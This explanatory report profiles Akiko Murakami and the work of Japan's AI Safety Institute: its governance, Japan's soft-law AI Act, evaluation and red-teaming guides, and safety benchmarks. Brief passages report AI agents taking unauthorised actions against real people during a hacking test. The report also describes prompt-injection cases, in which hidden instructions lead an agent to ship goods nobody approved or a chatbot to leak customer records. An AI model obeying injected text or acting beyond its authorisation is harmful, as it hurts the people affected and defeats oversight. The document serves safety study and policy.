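# Akiko Murakami's public views as first director of Japan's AI Safety Institute

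## Who Murakami is, what the institute is, and where she has spoken

Akiko Murakami (村上明子) is a Japanese language-technology researcher and insurance executive. In February 2024 she became the first executive director of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI, though Japanese sources usually write AISI). AI safety institutes are government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI and develop ways to test AI systems for them. Japan's was the third, after those of Britain and the United States. Murakami also holds a senior post at Sompo Japan Insurance, a large non-life insurer. In her talks she mostly argues for using AI more, and she presents safety work as what lets cautious Japanese companies do so.

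### Career and dual role

Murakami joined IBM Japan's Tokyo research laboratory in April 1999. According to *Akiko Murakami*, a biography from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, she spent 16 years at IBM Research on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), text mining and social analysis. She then worked for five years as an architect on Watson, IBM's line of AI products. In 2015 she helped found a group that brings IT to disaster relief, and until March 2024 she taught part-time at Kyoto University's Disaster Prevention Research Institute. Before 2024 she had worked extensively on language technology and risk, but had not held a post in AI safety research.

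She moved to Sompo Japan in April 2021 to work on its digital transformation, and a year later became an executive officer and its chief digital officer. In April 2024 her title changed to chief data officer. In April 2025, while also running the institute, she took on the same role for the whole group at the parent company, Sompo Holdings.

Murakami's slides give different dates for when she became director. *AIのリスクと安全性* ("AI's risks and safety"; Murakami, 2025), a deck from late May 2025, gives April 2024, as does *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* (Murakami, 2025), a July deck on AI safety around the world. *生成AIの社会的影響について* ("On the social impact of generative AI"; Murakami, 2025), from June, gives February 2024.

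Murakami became director in February 2024. Slides at the Foreign Press Center Japan, FPCJ (2025), give the date as 14 February, the day the institute opened. In *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介*, a deck on the institute's website introducing it and its place in Japan's AI strategy, Murakami (2024) also wrote that she became director when it was founded. The April 2024 date is probably a copying error between neighbouring lines of her CV, since her title at Sompo Japan changed that month.

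She was still director on 1 July 2026, when Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) listed her at the head of its executive team. No later dated confirmation is available, so she may or may not still be director at the end of 2026.

Besides these two jobs, Murakami's May 2025 slides list her as deputy chair of the Cabinet Office's study group on AI regulation, whose interim report became the basis of Japan's AI Act, the 2025 law on promoting AI research, development and use. She also chaired a planning subcommittee on the digital economy at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, and sat on advisory bodies for the Digital Agency, the privacy regulator and the Tokyo government.

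Murakami helped to prepare the Japanese AI Act and is an executive of an insurer that would have to follow the rules, so neither her approval of Japan's approach nor her account of what companies need is an outside assessment. That doesn't make her wrong, and someone who has to deploy AI in an insurer probably knows things about it that a full-time official doesn't. She has not hidden the overlap either. In the same deck, she used insurance payouts as an example of a decision where consumers have a right to know what AI is in use and whether it is correct.

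### How Japan founded the institute

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. That May, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks on international rules for generative AI, and by October the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI systems. In November, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit. According to English slides at FPCJ (2025), that summit started the discussion about building permanent institutions for AI safety, and Britain and the United States then set theirs up. In December, the G7 agreed on a fuller policy framework, and Kishida announced that Japan would have an AI safety institute too.

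The institute opened about two months later, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), an existing public body. (The institute's July 2026 slides expand IPA as "Innovation Platform Agency".) The EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, a notice based on information from the economy ministry, describes a narrow purpose at launch, which was to examine methods for evaluating AI safety "and other related matters". The ministry was to contribute the knowledge and contacts it had built up through IPA and a national research institute, AIST.

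### Who decides what

The government spread authority over J-AISI across three levels:

- **The liaison council.** The Cabinet Office runs it. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, from defence to agriculture, along with five public bodies: IPA, AIST, the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics and the communications institute NICT. The council settles government policy on AI safety, and the institute reports its plans and results to it.
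- **The steering committee.** Murakami chairs it as director. Its members come from the partner research bodies and, at division-director level, from the ministries. It deliberates on the institute's own programme.
- **The secretariat.** This is the staff at IPA, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

More ministries have become involved since the launch. Kenji Hiramoto, now one of Murakami's deputies, counted ten in *241205AI safety initiative in Japan* in December 2024 (Hiramoto, 2024).

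In practice, Murakami runs a programme within a policy that ministries set. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls the institute a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information-management rules, and says the layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. It adds that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make it harder to recruit in a field already short of people.

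The institute is also small. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, including part-timers, compared with roughly 200 at the British institute and 60 at the American one.

As a part-time director who answers to a council of twelve ministries, Murakami has little room to contradict the government in public. Her official statements would probably agree with government policy whatever she privately thought, so readers can learn more about her views from the points she adds herself.

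### The public record, by date

Murakami has often spoken in public, but few of her words are on record. The fullest text comes from an online round table that Japan Spotlight, the English-language magazine of the Japan Economic Foundation, held on 4 April 2024. The Japanese version, Japan Spotlight's *AIは、人間の敵か味方か* (2024) ("Is AI humanity's enemy or friend?"), came out on 10 May.

The best guide to the rest of 2024 is a slide in the deck Murakami presented that October at CEATEC, a large Japanese technology trade fair. It lists the international meetings she and her staff had attended so far that year. Event organisers' speaker pages give her job titles but contain nothing she said: UN Global Compact's *Akiko Murakami*, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Akiko Murakami* and SCAI's *Akiko Murakami* (2025), the last for the Singapore Conference on AI. From May 2025 on, the record is mainly slide decks.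 Her own most recent deck, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (Murakami, 2026), covers what the institute plans to do from fiscal 2026.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2024 | Round table with Yutaka Matsuo and Chizuru Suga | Magazine readers in Japan and abroad | Edited text in Japanese and English, from Japan Spotlight |
| 16 April 2024 | Stanford AI symposium: panel with the US and UK directors | University symposium | Entry in the October 2024 list by Murakami |
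| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit: high-level round table and AI Global Forum | Governments, including African and Asian states | Entry in the same list |
| 31 May 2024 | Asia Tech x Singapore: online panel with the US director | Technology conference | Entry in the same list; speaker page |
| 22 and 24 September 2024 | UN Summit of the Future; UN Global Compact Leaders Summit | Officials responsible for AI; business leaders | Entries in the same list; speaker page for the second |
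| 17 October 2024 | CEATEC | Trade-fair visitors | Slide deck |
| 26 April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI | Conference participants | Page listing her as a contributor |
| Late May 2025 | Talk on AI risk and safety | Researchers | Slide deck |
| June 2025 | Talk on the social impact of generative AI | Probably NICT, the subject of the last agenda item | Slide deck |
| July 2025 | Slides on Japan's AI policy at the Foreign Press Center | Foreign correspondents | Slides in Japanese and English |
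| 23 July 2025 | Talk on AI safety around the world | Probably language-model researchers: the National Institute of Informatics hosts the slides | Slide deck |
| January 2026 | Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI, which J-AISI hosted with the Cabinet Office | Safety institutes and policy officials | Account by the Japan AI Safety Institute |
| 10 March 2026 | Report meeting of the institute's business working group | Companies and other participants | Slide deck |

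A few of the table's entries are uncertain. The Foreign Press Center slides include a profile of Murakami, which suggests that she presented them but doesn't prove it. The January 2026 account names her as director of the co-hosting institute, not as a speaker. The Asia Tech x page lists her as a virtual speaker under a header dated 29 May 2025, but her own list dates the online panel to May 2024. Either she appeared in both years, or the organisers put a new header on an old page.

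The table leaves out other events because it is unclear whether Murakami spoke at them. Her May 2025 deck listed two under "top-level" cooperation: the first meeting of the International Network, the group of national AI safety institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024, and the Paris AI summit of February 2025. This shows little more than that the institute took part at a senior level. The institute also reports speaking at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, in the main programme and at a side event, but doesn't name the speaker. On 29 October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American AI company Anthropic and named Murakami as its director in the announcement. The signing was a public act of the institute under her, but not a statement of her views.

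No full press interview, podcast or video with her is easy to find. Some may well exist, especially in Japanese, and a good interview would be more useful than several of the slide decks.

### How to read slides and an edited round table

The round table is the best evidence of how Murakami argues when questioned, but Naoyuki Haraoka, the magazine's editor-in-chief, wrote up and translated the English text with the help of an outside firm, so the exact phrasing is at least as much his as hers. Matsuo, who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, and Suga, who ran the economy ministry's digital economy division, both praised Japan's approach, and nobody pressed Murakami on whether voluntary guidance would be enough. The discussion is also old, having taken place just seven weeks after the institute opened.

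The slide decks are more recent and there are more of them, but they don't record what Murakami said as she presented them. She may have qualified a bold claim at length or not at all. Much of the material also isn't personal, which makes it poor evidence about Murakami, though good evidence about J-AISI. Her decks include Cabinet Office summaries, news digests and standard charts of the institute's structure and role. Versions of those charts also appear in the institute's general presentation of July 2026.

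The slides that make an argument seem more likely to reflect her own views. In both the May and June 2025 decks, for instance, she gave a whole slide to the claim that the greatest risk of AI is being too afraid to use it. That slide is not in the institute's general presentation, and she had made a milder version of the claim at the round table a year earlier. When an idea appears in both her reported speech and several decks, it seems fair to call it her view.

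It is harder to tell in which capacity she holds it. At the round table, she was careful to say which role she was speaking in. Her answer to one question on regulation began "speaking from a corporate perspective", continued "as the executive director of AISI", and then moved to "In my personal opinion". Her case for guidelines over statutes comes after that last phrase, so it is not strictly the institute's position.

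Slides rarely have labels of that kind. The closest equivalent is the title page, which lists both her institute and Sompo titles for the May and 23 July 2025 talks, but only the directorship for the June 2025 and March 2026 talks. The title page isn't much help in separating her views as an official from her views as an executive, because the May and June decks share most of their argument, often slide for slide.

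## Why she calls not using AI the greatest risk, and what rules she wants

Murakami's case for using AI starts with Japan's shrinking workforce. At the April 2024 round table in Japan Spotlight, she said that companies would have to make up for missing workers with technology. Automating only simple tasks would no longer be enough, she said, so AI would have to take on some of the harder work as well.

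In her May 2025 slides, Murakami added productivity to the argument. Japan's productivity is low by international standards, she wrote, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has criticised Japanese companies for investing too slowly in digital technology and automation and recommends that they use AI more. But Japanese companies tend to follow precedent and avoid risk, so they are struggling to adopt it. She proposes education about AI safety, because cautious companies that trust AI to be safe will use it more and innovate more.

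She had explained the caution at the round table, saying that people most fear what they don't understand and overestimate its risks. She said someone therefore has to identify the real risks and explain them to people who aren't engineers or researchers.

From this, Murakami concluded on her slides that the greatest risk of AI is to fear it and not use it. A company that doesn't use AI can't become more efficient, so it becomes less competitive, and it can't speed up innovation either. She made this the last slide of her talk in July 2025.

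Murakami said Japan ranked last in the G7 and 23rd in the OECD for productivity in 2023. This is hard to check because she named no source and didn't say whether she meant output per hour or per worker, which can give different ranks. The exact rank matters little to her argument, which only requires that productivity be low.

The bigger problem is the word "greatest" on her slide, which reads more like a slogan than a conclusion. Her premises support the claim that holding back harms a Japanese company, but they don't support ranking that harm first, because she never compared it with anything else that could go wrong with AI. Her milder claim at the round table, that not using AI may be a risk, is much easier to defend.

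A company that avoids AI mostly harms itself, its staff and its shareholders, while one that uses AI badly often harms people who had no say in the decision, such as job applicants and customers.

### How much of the problem is fear

As evidence of fear about AI, Murakami cited two 2025 surveys by JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that promotes the digital economy. By her account, more than 45% of companies in one survey used generative AI at work, and their main worries were information leaks and inaccurate answers. In the other, which covered consumers, more people were using AI privately than a year earlier and more called it useful, but many worried about wrong answers.

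These results show that worry is common, but not that it keeps companies from using AI. Almost half of the companies were using AI anyway, and people who use it every day might worry more about errors because they have seen some. A test of her claim would have to compare AI use at worried companies with AI use at similar companies that are less worried.

Better support comes from surveys collected in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report of the government study group on AI regulation. One survey asked 620 people who were undecided about generative AI, or didn't want to use it, what would change their minds. The most common answers, at 22%, were a way to monitor and audit its use, a way to tell facts from falsehoods, and rules on privacy and leaks. Fewer people chose learning about its benefits. Another survey found that Japanese companies worried more than American ones about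 unstable quality, opaque processes and fake content, and that fewer of them had measures to manage such risks.

But fear is only one obstacle to adoption. Shoji Watanabe, in slides for a September 2025 talk on the state of AI in Japan, listed three reasons adoption is slow: companies don't see the benefits, they worry about malfunctions, and they have few in-house IT staff because they mostly outsource software development. Murakami said at the round table that not every company can employ AI engineers, that many struggle to fit AI into their work, and that most Japanese users find it hard to accept tools in English.

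Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the study group, gave a different explanation at the same event, according to the Japanese text of Japan Spotlight. He said that staff in Japanese companies avoid taking personal responsibility. If a language model's training data might contain personal information, a lawyer has to answer that the whole model might legally count as personal information, and then nobody dares to go ahead. He wanted the government to set precedents so that individual employees wouldn't have to bear the risk. This is also fear, but of blame, and a better understanding of AI wouldn't remove it.

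Murakami is probably right that assurance would speed up adoption in some companies. It would do much less for a small company with no engineers and no clear use for AI.

### Safety and peace of mind

Murakami distinguishes between two Japanese words that official documents often combine. *Anzen* is safety, which she defined using the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". *Anshin* is peace of mind, or the absence of worry. She used a dictionary definition for it and called it largely subjective. She concluded that people need both the technical means to use AI safely and the information that would let them use it without worry.

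The distinction is useful because how safe people feel doesn't always match how safe a system is. Murakami mostly worries about companies that avoid a system which is in fact safe enough. But people sometimes feel at ease with a system that isn't safe, and a campaign to reassure them would then make things worse. She addresses this on one of her slides, where she asks what happens if the AI is wrong and how anyone should decide that a system counts as safe. Under the standard, someone still has to decide which risks are tolerable, and for whom.

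Peace of mind (anshin) may also require more law than she has asked for, including binding rules. In an international survey that the study group cited, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries, and 77% said that AI needed regulation. In a separate survey of 4,000 people, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against misuse and crime, the most common request.

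### Her list of risks, and her cases

Murakami divides the risks of AI into two groups:

- **Technical risks:** misjudgements, wrong answers, bias from data or logic, hallucination (a model making things up), and failures of safety or security.
- **Social risks:** invasion of privacy, political misuse, use for illicit ends, concentration of power, infringement of property rights, and environmental damage.

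Companies face legal and reputational risks on top of these.

The groups aren't clearly separated, so they work better as a checklist than as an explanation of where harm comes from. In the same deck, she classed a man's use of chatbots to write ransomware as a social risk, and three teenagers' use of AI to write a program that broke into a mobile operator's systems as a technical risk, though both were cases of people using AI to commit crimes.

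Her technical cases include Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline refused to honour the discount, arguing that the passenger could have found the correct terms through a link. A tribunal in British Columbia ruled against the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. The ruling fits a point Murakami makes to companies elsewhere in her slides, that a business building a product on someone else's model still has to take its own safety measures.

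Amazon's recruiting tool is her main example of bias. From 2014, a team there developed a program to rate job applicants and trained it on ten years of CVs. Most applicants for technical jobs had been men, so the program learned to rate men higher and marked down CVs that mentioned, for instance, a women's chess club. Amazon tried to correct it, feared that new forms of discrimination would appear, and gave up the project.

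In the ransomware case, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man in May 2024 on suspicion of building the program using design information he got from several chatbots. He told police he had thought AI could do anything if he asked it. They found no damage from the program.

Murakami's cases are concrete and well chosen for companies. Nearly all are harms that a court, the police or the company itself could deal with afterwards. (An exception is the suicide of a Belgian man after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot.) Someone who thinks mainly about such cases will naturally find existing law and good guidance close to sufficient. But Air Canada compensated its passenger only because binding law required it to.

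### From guidelines to the Japanese AI Act

In April 2024, Murakami wanted guidelines rather than a law. She argued that complete freedom makes companies more afraid, whereas guidelines work like guardrails by showing where the danger begins. She also argued that rigid rules would struggle to keep up with the technology, because time passes between making a law and enforcing it. Ideally, she thought, the government would publish its current views and update them as the technology changes, with companies and academics telling it what they see.

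Only the second reason favours guidelines over law, since a clear statute would also show companies where the danger begins. How much the second reason matters depends on the kind of law. A list of banned techniques would become outdated quickly, but a duty to report serious accidents probably wouldn't.

Four months later she became deputy chair of the study group, which the government had set up under its AI Strategy Council. Prime Minister Kishida told members at the first meeting to use guidelines as the base and add measures according to the size of the risk. Fumiko Kudo, one of the members, later quoted his remarks in a presentation. His instructions partly set the group's direction and were close to Murakami's own position, so the group's conclusions are weak evidence that she was right.

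The group met seven times, heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, and finished its report on 4 February 2025. It judged that penalties make rules easier to enforce but can hold back the field, and that defining exactly what they cover takes time. It considered guidelines fast and flexible, but dependent on companies choosing to follow them. It placed a law without penalties in between, because stating a duty in law puts some pressure on companies at home and abroad. The group also thought that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new regulation might make them hesitate more than necessary.

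The interim report recommended relying first on companies' own efforts and existing laws, and regulating only where voluntary efforts couldn't be expected to work. It also called for a new law to create a central body for AI policy and a national strategy, and to give the government a basis for requesting information from companies, including foreign ones. The Japan Times (2024) described the December 2024 draft as calling for a law to secure developers' cooperation when AI causes a serious problem. According to the official English summary, *Overviews of Interim Report* (AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group), the aim was for Japan to become "the friendliest country in the world for developing and implementing AI".

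On 28 February 2025, the government submitted a bill based on the report, according to Matsushita's *Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Japan*. Parliament passed it on 28 May. The law came partly into force on 4 June and fully on 1 September, according to *日本のAI法制*, a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation by the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026). It has no penalties, and only Article 7 of its 28 articles is really addressed to companies, which must cooperate with government measures.

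Murakami describes the Japanese AI Act as a "soft-law approach" set out in hard law. Her slide places it between the EU's strict rules and penalties and the United States' industry-led deregulation. The label is fairly accurate. The act requires the government to set up a headquarters under the prime minister, draw up a basic plan and issue guidelines. It also lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. But the detailed standards for companies are in the guidelines, which officials can revise without going back to parliament. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies that the lack of penalties doesn't mean they can do nothing, because the guidelines set the expectations in practice.

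Japan passed a law, but it keeps most of what she had wanted from guidelines. It's unclear whether she changed her mind about legislation or came to see this act as compatible with her earlier view. The official minutes of the December 2024 meeting, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), don't settle this because they give members' remarks without names.

### The case for binding duties

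Some of the objections came from inside the study group. At the December meeting, one member described investment scams that use deepfakes, fake online shops and phishing with AI, and said that the technology was developing far faster than the law. Murakami preferred guidelines because law is slow, but this member wanted strict legal regulation of fraud because criminals were already exploiting the delay. On fraud the member seems to have the better argument, since criminals won't follow guidelines. But existing criminal law already covers much of it, and the group's report mentions a fraud case in which someone used generative AI to invent a woman and cheat people out of money.

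Another member challenged the assumption that Japanese companies follow soft law. Under the OECD's AI principles, which Japan helped write, people harmed by an AI decision should get an explanation and a chance to object. The member said that few companies knew the principles and that employers using AI in hiring didn't appear to follow this one. The member proposed first enforcing existing laws, and adding new ones where those left gaps.

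Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, is sympathetic to Japan's approach but sees similar limits. Guidelines can reduce unintentional harm, mainly in large companies. They often don't reach small and medium-sized businesses, and malicious actors ignore them.

The EU chose binding duties. According to the study group's summary, the EU's AI Act bans some uses outright and requires assessments before high-risk systems go on sale. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must evaluate them and report incidents. Such duties are attractive because they don't depend on a company's goodwill when honesty would hurt it. This matters for Japan because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used there, and the study group noted that it may be hard to get their cooperation.

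### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

People who worry most about catastrophe disagree with Murakami at a more basic level. They fear that AI will become capable enough to escape human control, or that someone will use it to build a biological or chemical weapon. Nobody could repair such harm, so on this view developers must show that a system is safe before they release it. They consider a few years of slower adoption a small loss by comparison.

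Murakami's slides touch on these dangers. In May 2025 she gave one slide to dual use, the potential for the same technology to serve good and malicious ends, and mentioned military, biological and chemical misuse. In May and June she also summarised the International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries contributed to. Her summary includes the use of AI in cyber and biological attacks, the difficulty of controlling AI systems, developers' incomplete understanding of how those systems work, and the limits of safety testing.

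If developers can't fully understand or reliably test their systems, education can't justify peace of mind about the most capable ones. Murakami didn't draw this conclusion on her slides, but she wrote that the worldwide debate had split between the "ultra-practical" and the "ultra-abstract", and that only researchers could close the gap. At the round table she had acknowledged a future risk from AI that surpasses human intelligence, but said that for companies the benefits were greater for now.

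The study group did not propose a specific rule to fill this gap either, though it said the government should consider regulating AI likely to cause serious harm to life or national security. Its report has a table that matches each risk of AI with the Japanese laws that apply. The only risk with the entry "none" is an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people) that humans can no longer control.

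Ichikawa thinks the main reason for this approach is cultural. He argues that Japanese people tend to see robots as friends and worry less than Westerners about AGI, so there is almost no debate in Japan about setting strict rules in advance. That may explain the policy, but it doesn't justify it, because people's level of worry is weak evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Murakami wants Japanese insurers, manufacturers and public offices to use AI that already exists, while worries about catastrophe mostly concern the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A government could encourage wider use of AI and still put binding duties on those companies. Murakami's argument about the risk of not using AI doesn't rule this out.

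Murakami's most recent slide deck, from 10 March 2026, predates most of that year's serious AI incidents, so it can't show whether they changed her mind. In it, she wrote that the institute would give technical support for drafting both soft and hard law, to regulate where necessary. This might be a step towards binding rules, or it might be nothing new, since her deputy Hiramoto had said in July 2024 that the institute isn't a regulator but gives technical support to the government bodies that are. The government may still change the rules, as its second basic plan for AI, from July 2026, calls for constant review of them, including the act.

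### What evidence would decide

The best evidence for the argument about non-use would come from companies that receive safety assurance, such as certification, at different times. If AI adoption rose faster in companies that got it early than in similar ones still waiting, that would support Murakami's view that fear holds back adoption. If adoption rose only where companies also hired engineers, Watanabe's explanation would be more plausible.

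The dispute over soft law depends on whether companies comply, which the government could measure. It could check how many small companies follow the guidelines and whether employers who use AI in hiring now explain their decisions. It could also publish how developers, especially foreign ones, respond to its requests for information. If a large developer refused such a request after a serious incident and faced no consequences, that would be strong evidence against a law without penalties.

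Evidence about catastrophe is harder to get. Years without one would prove little, because the worry is about systems more capable than those in use. Better evidence would come from near misses, such as an AI system evading its developer's controls or helping someone make real progress towards a weapon. If developers reported such events promptly and fixed the cause without being forced to, Murakami's approach would look much safer than its critics think. The case for binding duties would be strong if the Japanese government learned of them from the news.

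## What she says a safety institute should do: evaluation and standards

In her slides for the CEATEC trade fair in October 2024, when the institute was eight months old, Murakami presented it as a supporting body with three jobs. It would help the government by studying ways to evaluate AI and drafting standards, serve as a hub for safety work in Japanese companies and universities, and work with its counterparts abroad. She added in a note that the institute does not do its own research and development. That work was left to partner bodies such as RIKEN and NICT, which could publish joint work under the institute's name as well as their own.

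By March 2026 Murakami had become more ambitious, writing that the institute was working to be able to evaluate AI itself, as the British institute does.

### Testing AI or helping others test it

In her October 2024 slides, Murakami described the British institute as government-led and focused on evaluating and testing AI. It had about 100 staff and planned to hire many engineers. She described the American approach as industry-led, with an institute of about 30 people that aimed to grow to 80 and worked closely with a consortium of companies. In June 2025, she put the British staff at 180 and left the American figures unchanged.

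Her March 2026 slides group the countries differently. They now put Britain and the United States together as governments that have built their own ability to evaluate AI in order to secure a technical advantage. The EU relies on law and market rules, while Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and their research communities. In Japan, companies and the government would jointly build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), which the government would use for its own evaluations.

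The case for the British model is that a company testing its own product has reasons not to search too hard for faults. Outsiders can't check its results unless they have access to the model and people skilled enough to test it. A government team with both can warn ministers early. In April 2026 the British institute tested a preview of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and judged it a step up from earlier models, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*.

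The British institute, called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, also tests models that anyone can download. It found that the best recent ones were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This information is useful to a government planning its cyber defences, and guidance for companies would not have produced it.

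But the British model depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let the AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, though it gave access to similar American organisations. Testing can also cause harm. The institute's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

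The main argument for the model Murakami described in 2024 is that 30 people can write guidance that thousands of companies use, while no central team could test every hospital's or insurer's AI system. If those 30 people tested the most powerful models instead, they would probably repeat British work with less access. People who work in a field are also more likely to know which mistakes would hurt someone. The weakness is that an institute that only helps others test learns only what they choose to look for and report.

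Which approach is better seems to depend on the risk. If a chatbot gives customers wrong advice, the company running it is best placed to find out. If a model can find software weaknesses faster than defenders can fix them, the danger is in the model itself, and only its developer or a well-equipped outside evaluator can measure it. Japan's original design covered the first kind of risk much better than the second.

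### The two guides

The institute's main products from its first year are two guides from September 2024, one on what to evaluate and one on red teaming (testing a system from an attacker's point of view). Both are for people who develop or provide AI systems.

The evaluation guide defines safety evaluation as judging whether an AI system is appropriate in terms of six elements: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. From these it derives ten evaluation perspectives. An evaluator can check some of them by running test questions through the system and scoring the answers, while others need a person to look at how the company works. Murakami (2026) gave two examples of the latter in *AISIの活動紹介*, a May 2026 deck introducing the institute's work: whether the company properly tracks where its data came from, and whether it has written a system card, a document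 that describes the system.

The red-teaming guide is about testing the protections a company has already put in place. It covers who should do the testing and when, how to plan and carry out the attacks, and how to plan fixes for the weaknesses they reveal. Murakami called the guide a first step.

The institute revised both guides in March 2025. To the evaluation guide, it added material on multimodal AI, which handles images or sound as well as text. It also tried the red-teaming guide's method on a prototype system and attached the detailed procedure and reports to that guide so that companies could repeat the process.

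The Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledged in its 2025 status report that companies still needed specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error to turn the guides into tests. So in September 2025 it released a free open-source tool with test data based on the guides. Murakami explains in her slides that the tool reuses existing software for automatic scoring, such as the British institute's Inspect, so that Japan can concentrate on the parts that follow its own guides. About ten companies then joined a task force to say where the tool did and didn't fit their needs.

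This is sensible, practical work, done in the right order, with guidance first, then a worked trial, then software. But there seems to be no public figure for how many companies follow either guide, or for how many problems they have found by doing so.

### Why the whole system matters

In her June 2025 slides, Murakami argued that people need to consider the safety of the whole system as well as the model. Her diagram of a system includes design, data, building and tuning the model, the model's output, and the application around it.

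Suppose an insurer builds a chatbot to answer customers' questions about claims. It pays for access to another company's language model, writes instructions for it, connects it to policy documents and customer records, and puts it on its website. The model's developer has tested the model thoroughly, and it reliably refuses dangerous requests, but this is very little evidence about whether the chatbot is safe for the insurer's customers.

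One problem could be outdated documents. If the insurer forgets to replace an old policy, a chatbot that works correctly may still tell a customer about a rule that no longer applies. The insurer may then have to pay for the wrong answer, as Air Canada did.

Connecting the model to customer records also creates a risk of leaks through prompt injection, in which someone types instructions that make the system do things its developers didn't intend. Murakami warned that attackers could use this technique to extract personnel information or passwords. From the insurer's chatbot, they might get another customer's medical claim, which a model without access to the records couldn't leak.

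Following the guides, the insurer might first ask the chatbot a few hundred ordinary questions and compare its answers with the current policies. It could repeat some questions, changing only the customer's sex or age, to see whether the advice changes. A red team that includes someone who knows claims handling could then try to extract records or talk the chatbot into promising a payout. The insurer would fix any problems and test again before launch, and again whenever it changed the documents or the supplier updated the model.

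But the insurer has limited options for fixing problems. Murakami listed four ways engineers can reduce bias: cleaning the training data, adjusting the training, adjusting the model as it answers, and correcting the output afterwards. A company that rents a model can usually do only the last two. It can also add guardrails, which filter the model's inputs and outputs. Murakami is right that such a company has to take its own safety measures, but it can't do so well unless the developer tells it enough about the model.

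The argument is even stronger for AI that acts. In March 2026 Murakami described a care robot that guides people around a building. When it is pushing someone in a wheelchair, it has to avoid the escalator, but with a child who can walk, it should take the child's hand and use the escalator. Whether "go to the escalator" is a safe output therefore depends on who is with the robot. In another of her examples, an AI agent that plans a factory's production reads an outside report containing hidden instructions and sends out a shipment that nobody approved. She wrote that evaluators of agents should check whether risks arise along the way as well as whether the agent reaches its goal.

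System-level testing can't replace testing of the model, though. If a widely used model has a hidden flaw, every company that builds on it inherits the flaw, and few of them could find it. An insurer, for example, isn't going to check whether the model behind its chatbot could help someone attack a power grid.

### Sector groups

Murakami wants to address the problem of reach by having each industry work out its own tests. In March 2025 the institute set up a working group for this, and more than 30 organisations have joined. Two of its four subgroups cover particular fields, healthcare and robotics. The other two cover data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard), which affect every field.

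Each subgroup picks a realistic use of AI, discusses what could go wrong, runs trials, and writes guides or builds test data for its field. Murakami claims in her slides that society will accept AI more readily when a field's own experts publish the guidance and test results. In March 2026 she asked the members to consider AI agents and robots next, and asked ministries to propose subgroups for other fields.

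This fits her wider argument that assurance leads to adoption, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because private companies make up most of the working group and would gain from easy tests. Ministries take part only as observers. The institute could reduce the problem by publishing trials that went badly as well as those that went well.

### AnswerCarefully and JAI-Trust

AnswerCarefully is a collection of risky questions in Japanese, each with a safe answer. Researchers at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), one of the AI Safety Institute's partners, built it to train and test language models. Satoshi Sekine, who works on language-model safety at NII and was one of Murakami's deputies by July 2026, described it in an October 2025 talk, *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」ご紹介とお誘い*.

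The second version, from September 2024, has 1,800 manually written items. Developers can train on 1,464 of them, and the other 336 are for testing, with six for each of 56 types of harm. The researchers adapted an existing classification called Do-Not-Answer and added problems that matter particularly in Japan, such as discrimination by birthplace and phone scams in which the caller pretends to be a relative. The answers prioritize avoiding harm and give useful information where possible.

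Sekine showed that a small amount of such data can make a model safer. When his group asked an early version of LLM-jp, a Japanese model, for cruel ways to kill someone, it gave a list. After training on a few hundred safety examples, it refused. The group later trained a much larger version on AnswerCarefully and about 68,000 synthetic examples. Sekine reported that human graders found it far safer and more useful than GPT-3.5 and an Anthropic model.

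That comparison doesn't show that the Japanese model was safer in general. The questions seem to have come from the same collection as some of the training data, which would favour a model trained on that data. The rival models also date from 2023 and 2024. In addition, a model can score well on risky questions by refusing too often. Sekine planned to address this with borderline questions, which look dangerous but are fine to answer.

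JAI-Trust, the project Murakami presented on 21 May 2026, is a much broader benchmark. It began in October 2025 under a different name, with Sekine and Murakami both on its executive group, and 74 people had joined by the end of that month. They are unpaid volunteers. The draft plan had eight main areas:

- general safety, which includes bias, leaks, misuse, false information and the risks of talking to AI
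- specialist fields such as health and law
- jailbreaks, or tricks that get round a model's safeguards
- security
- AI agents
- multimodal AI
- robotics
- a platform for running the tests
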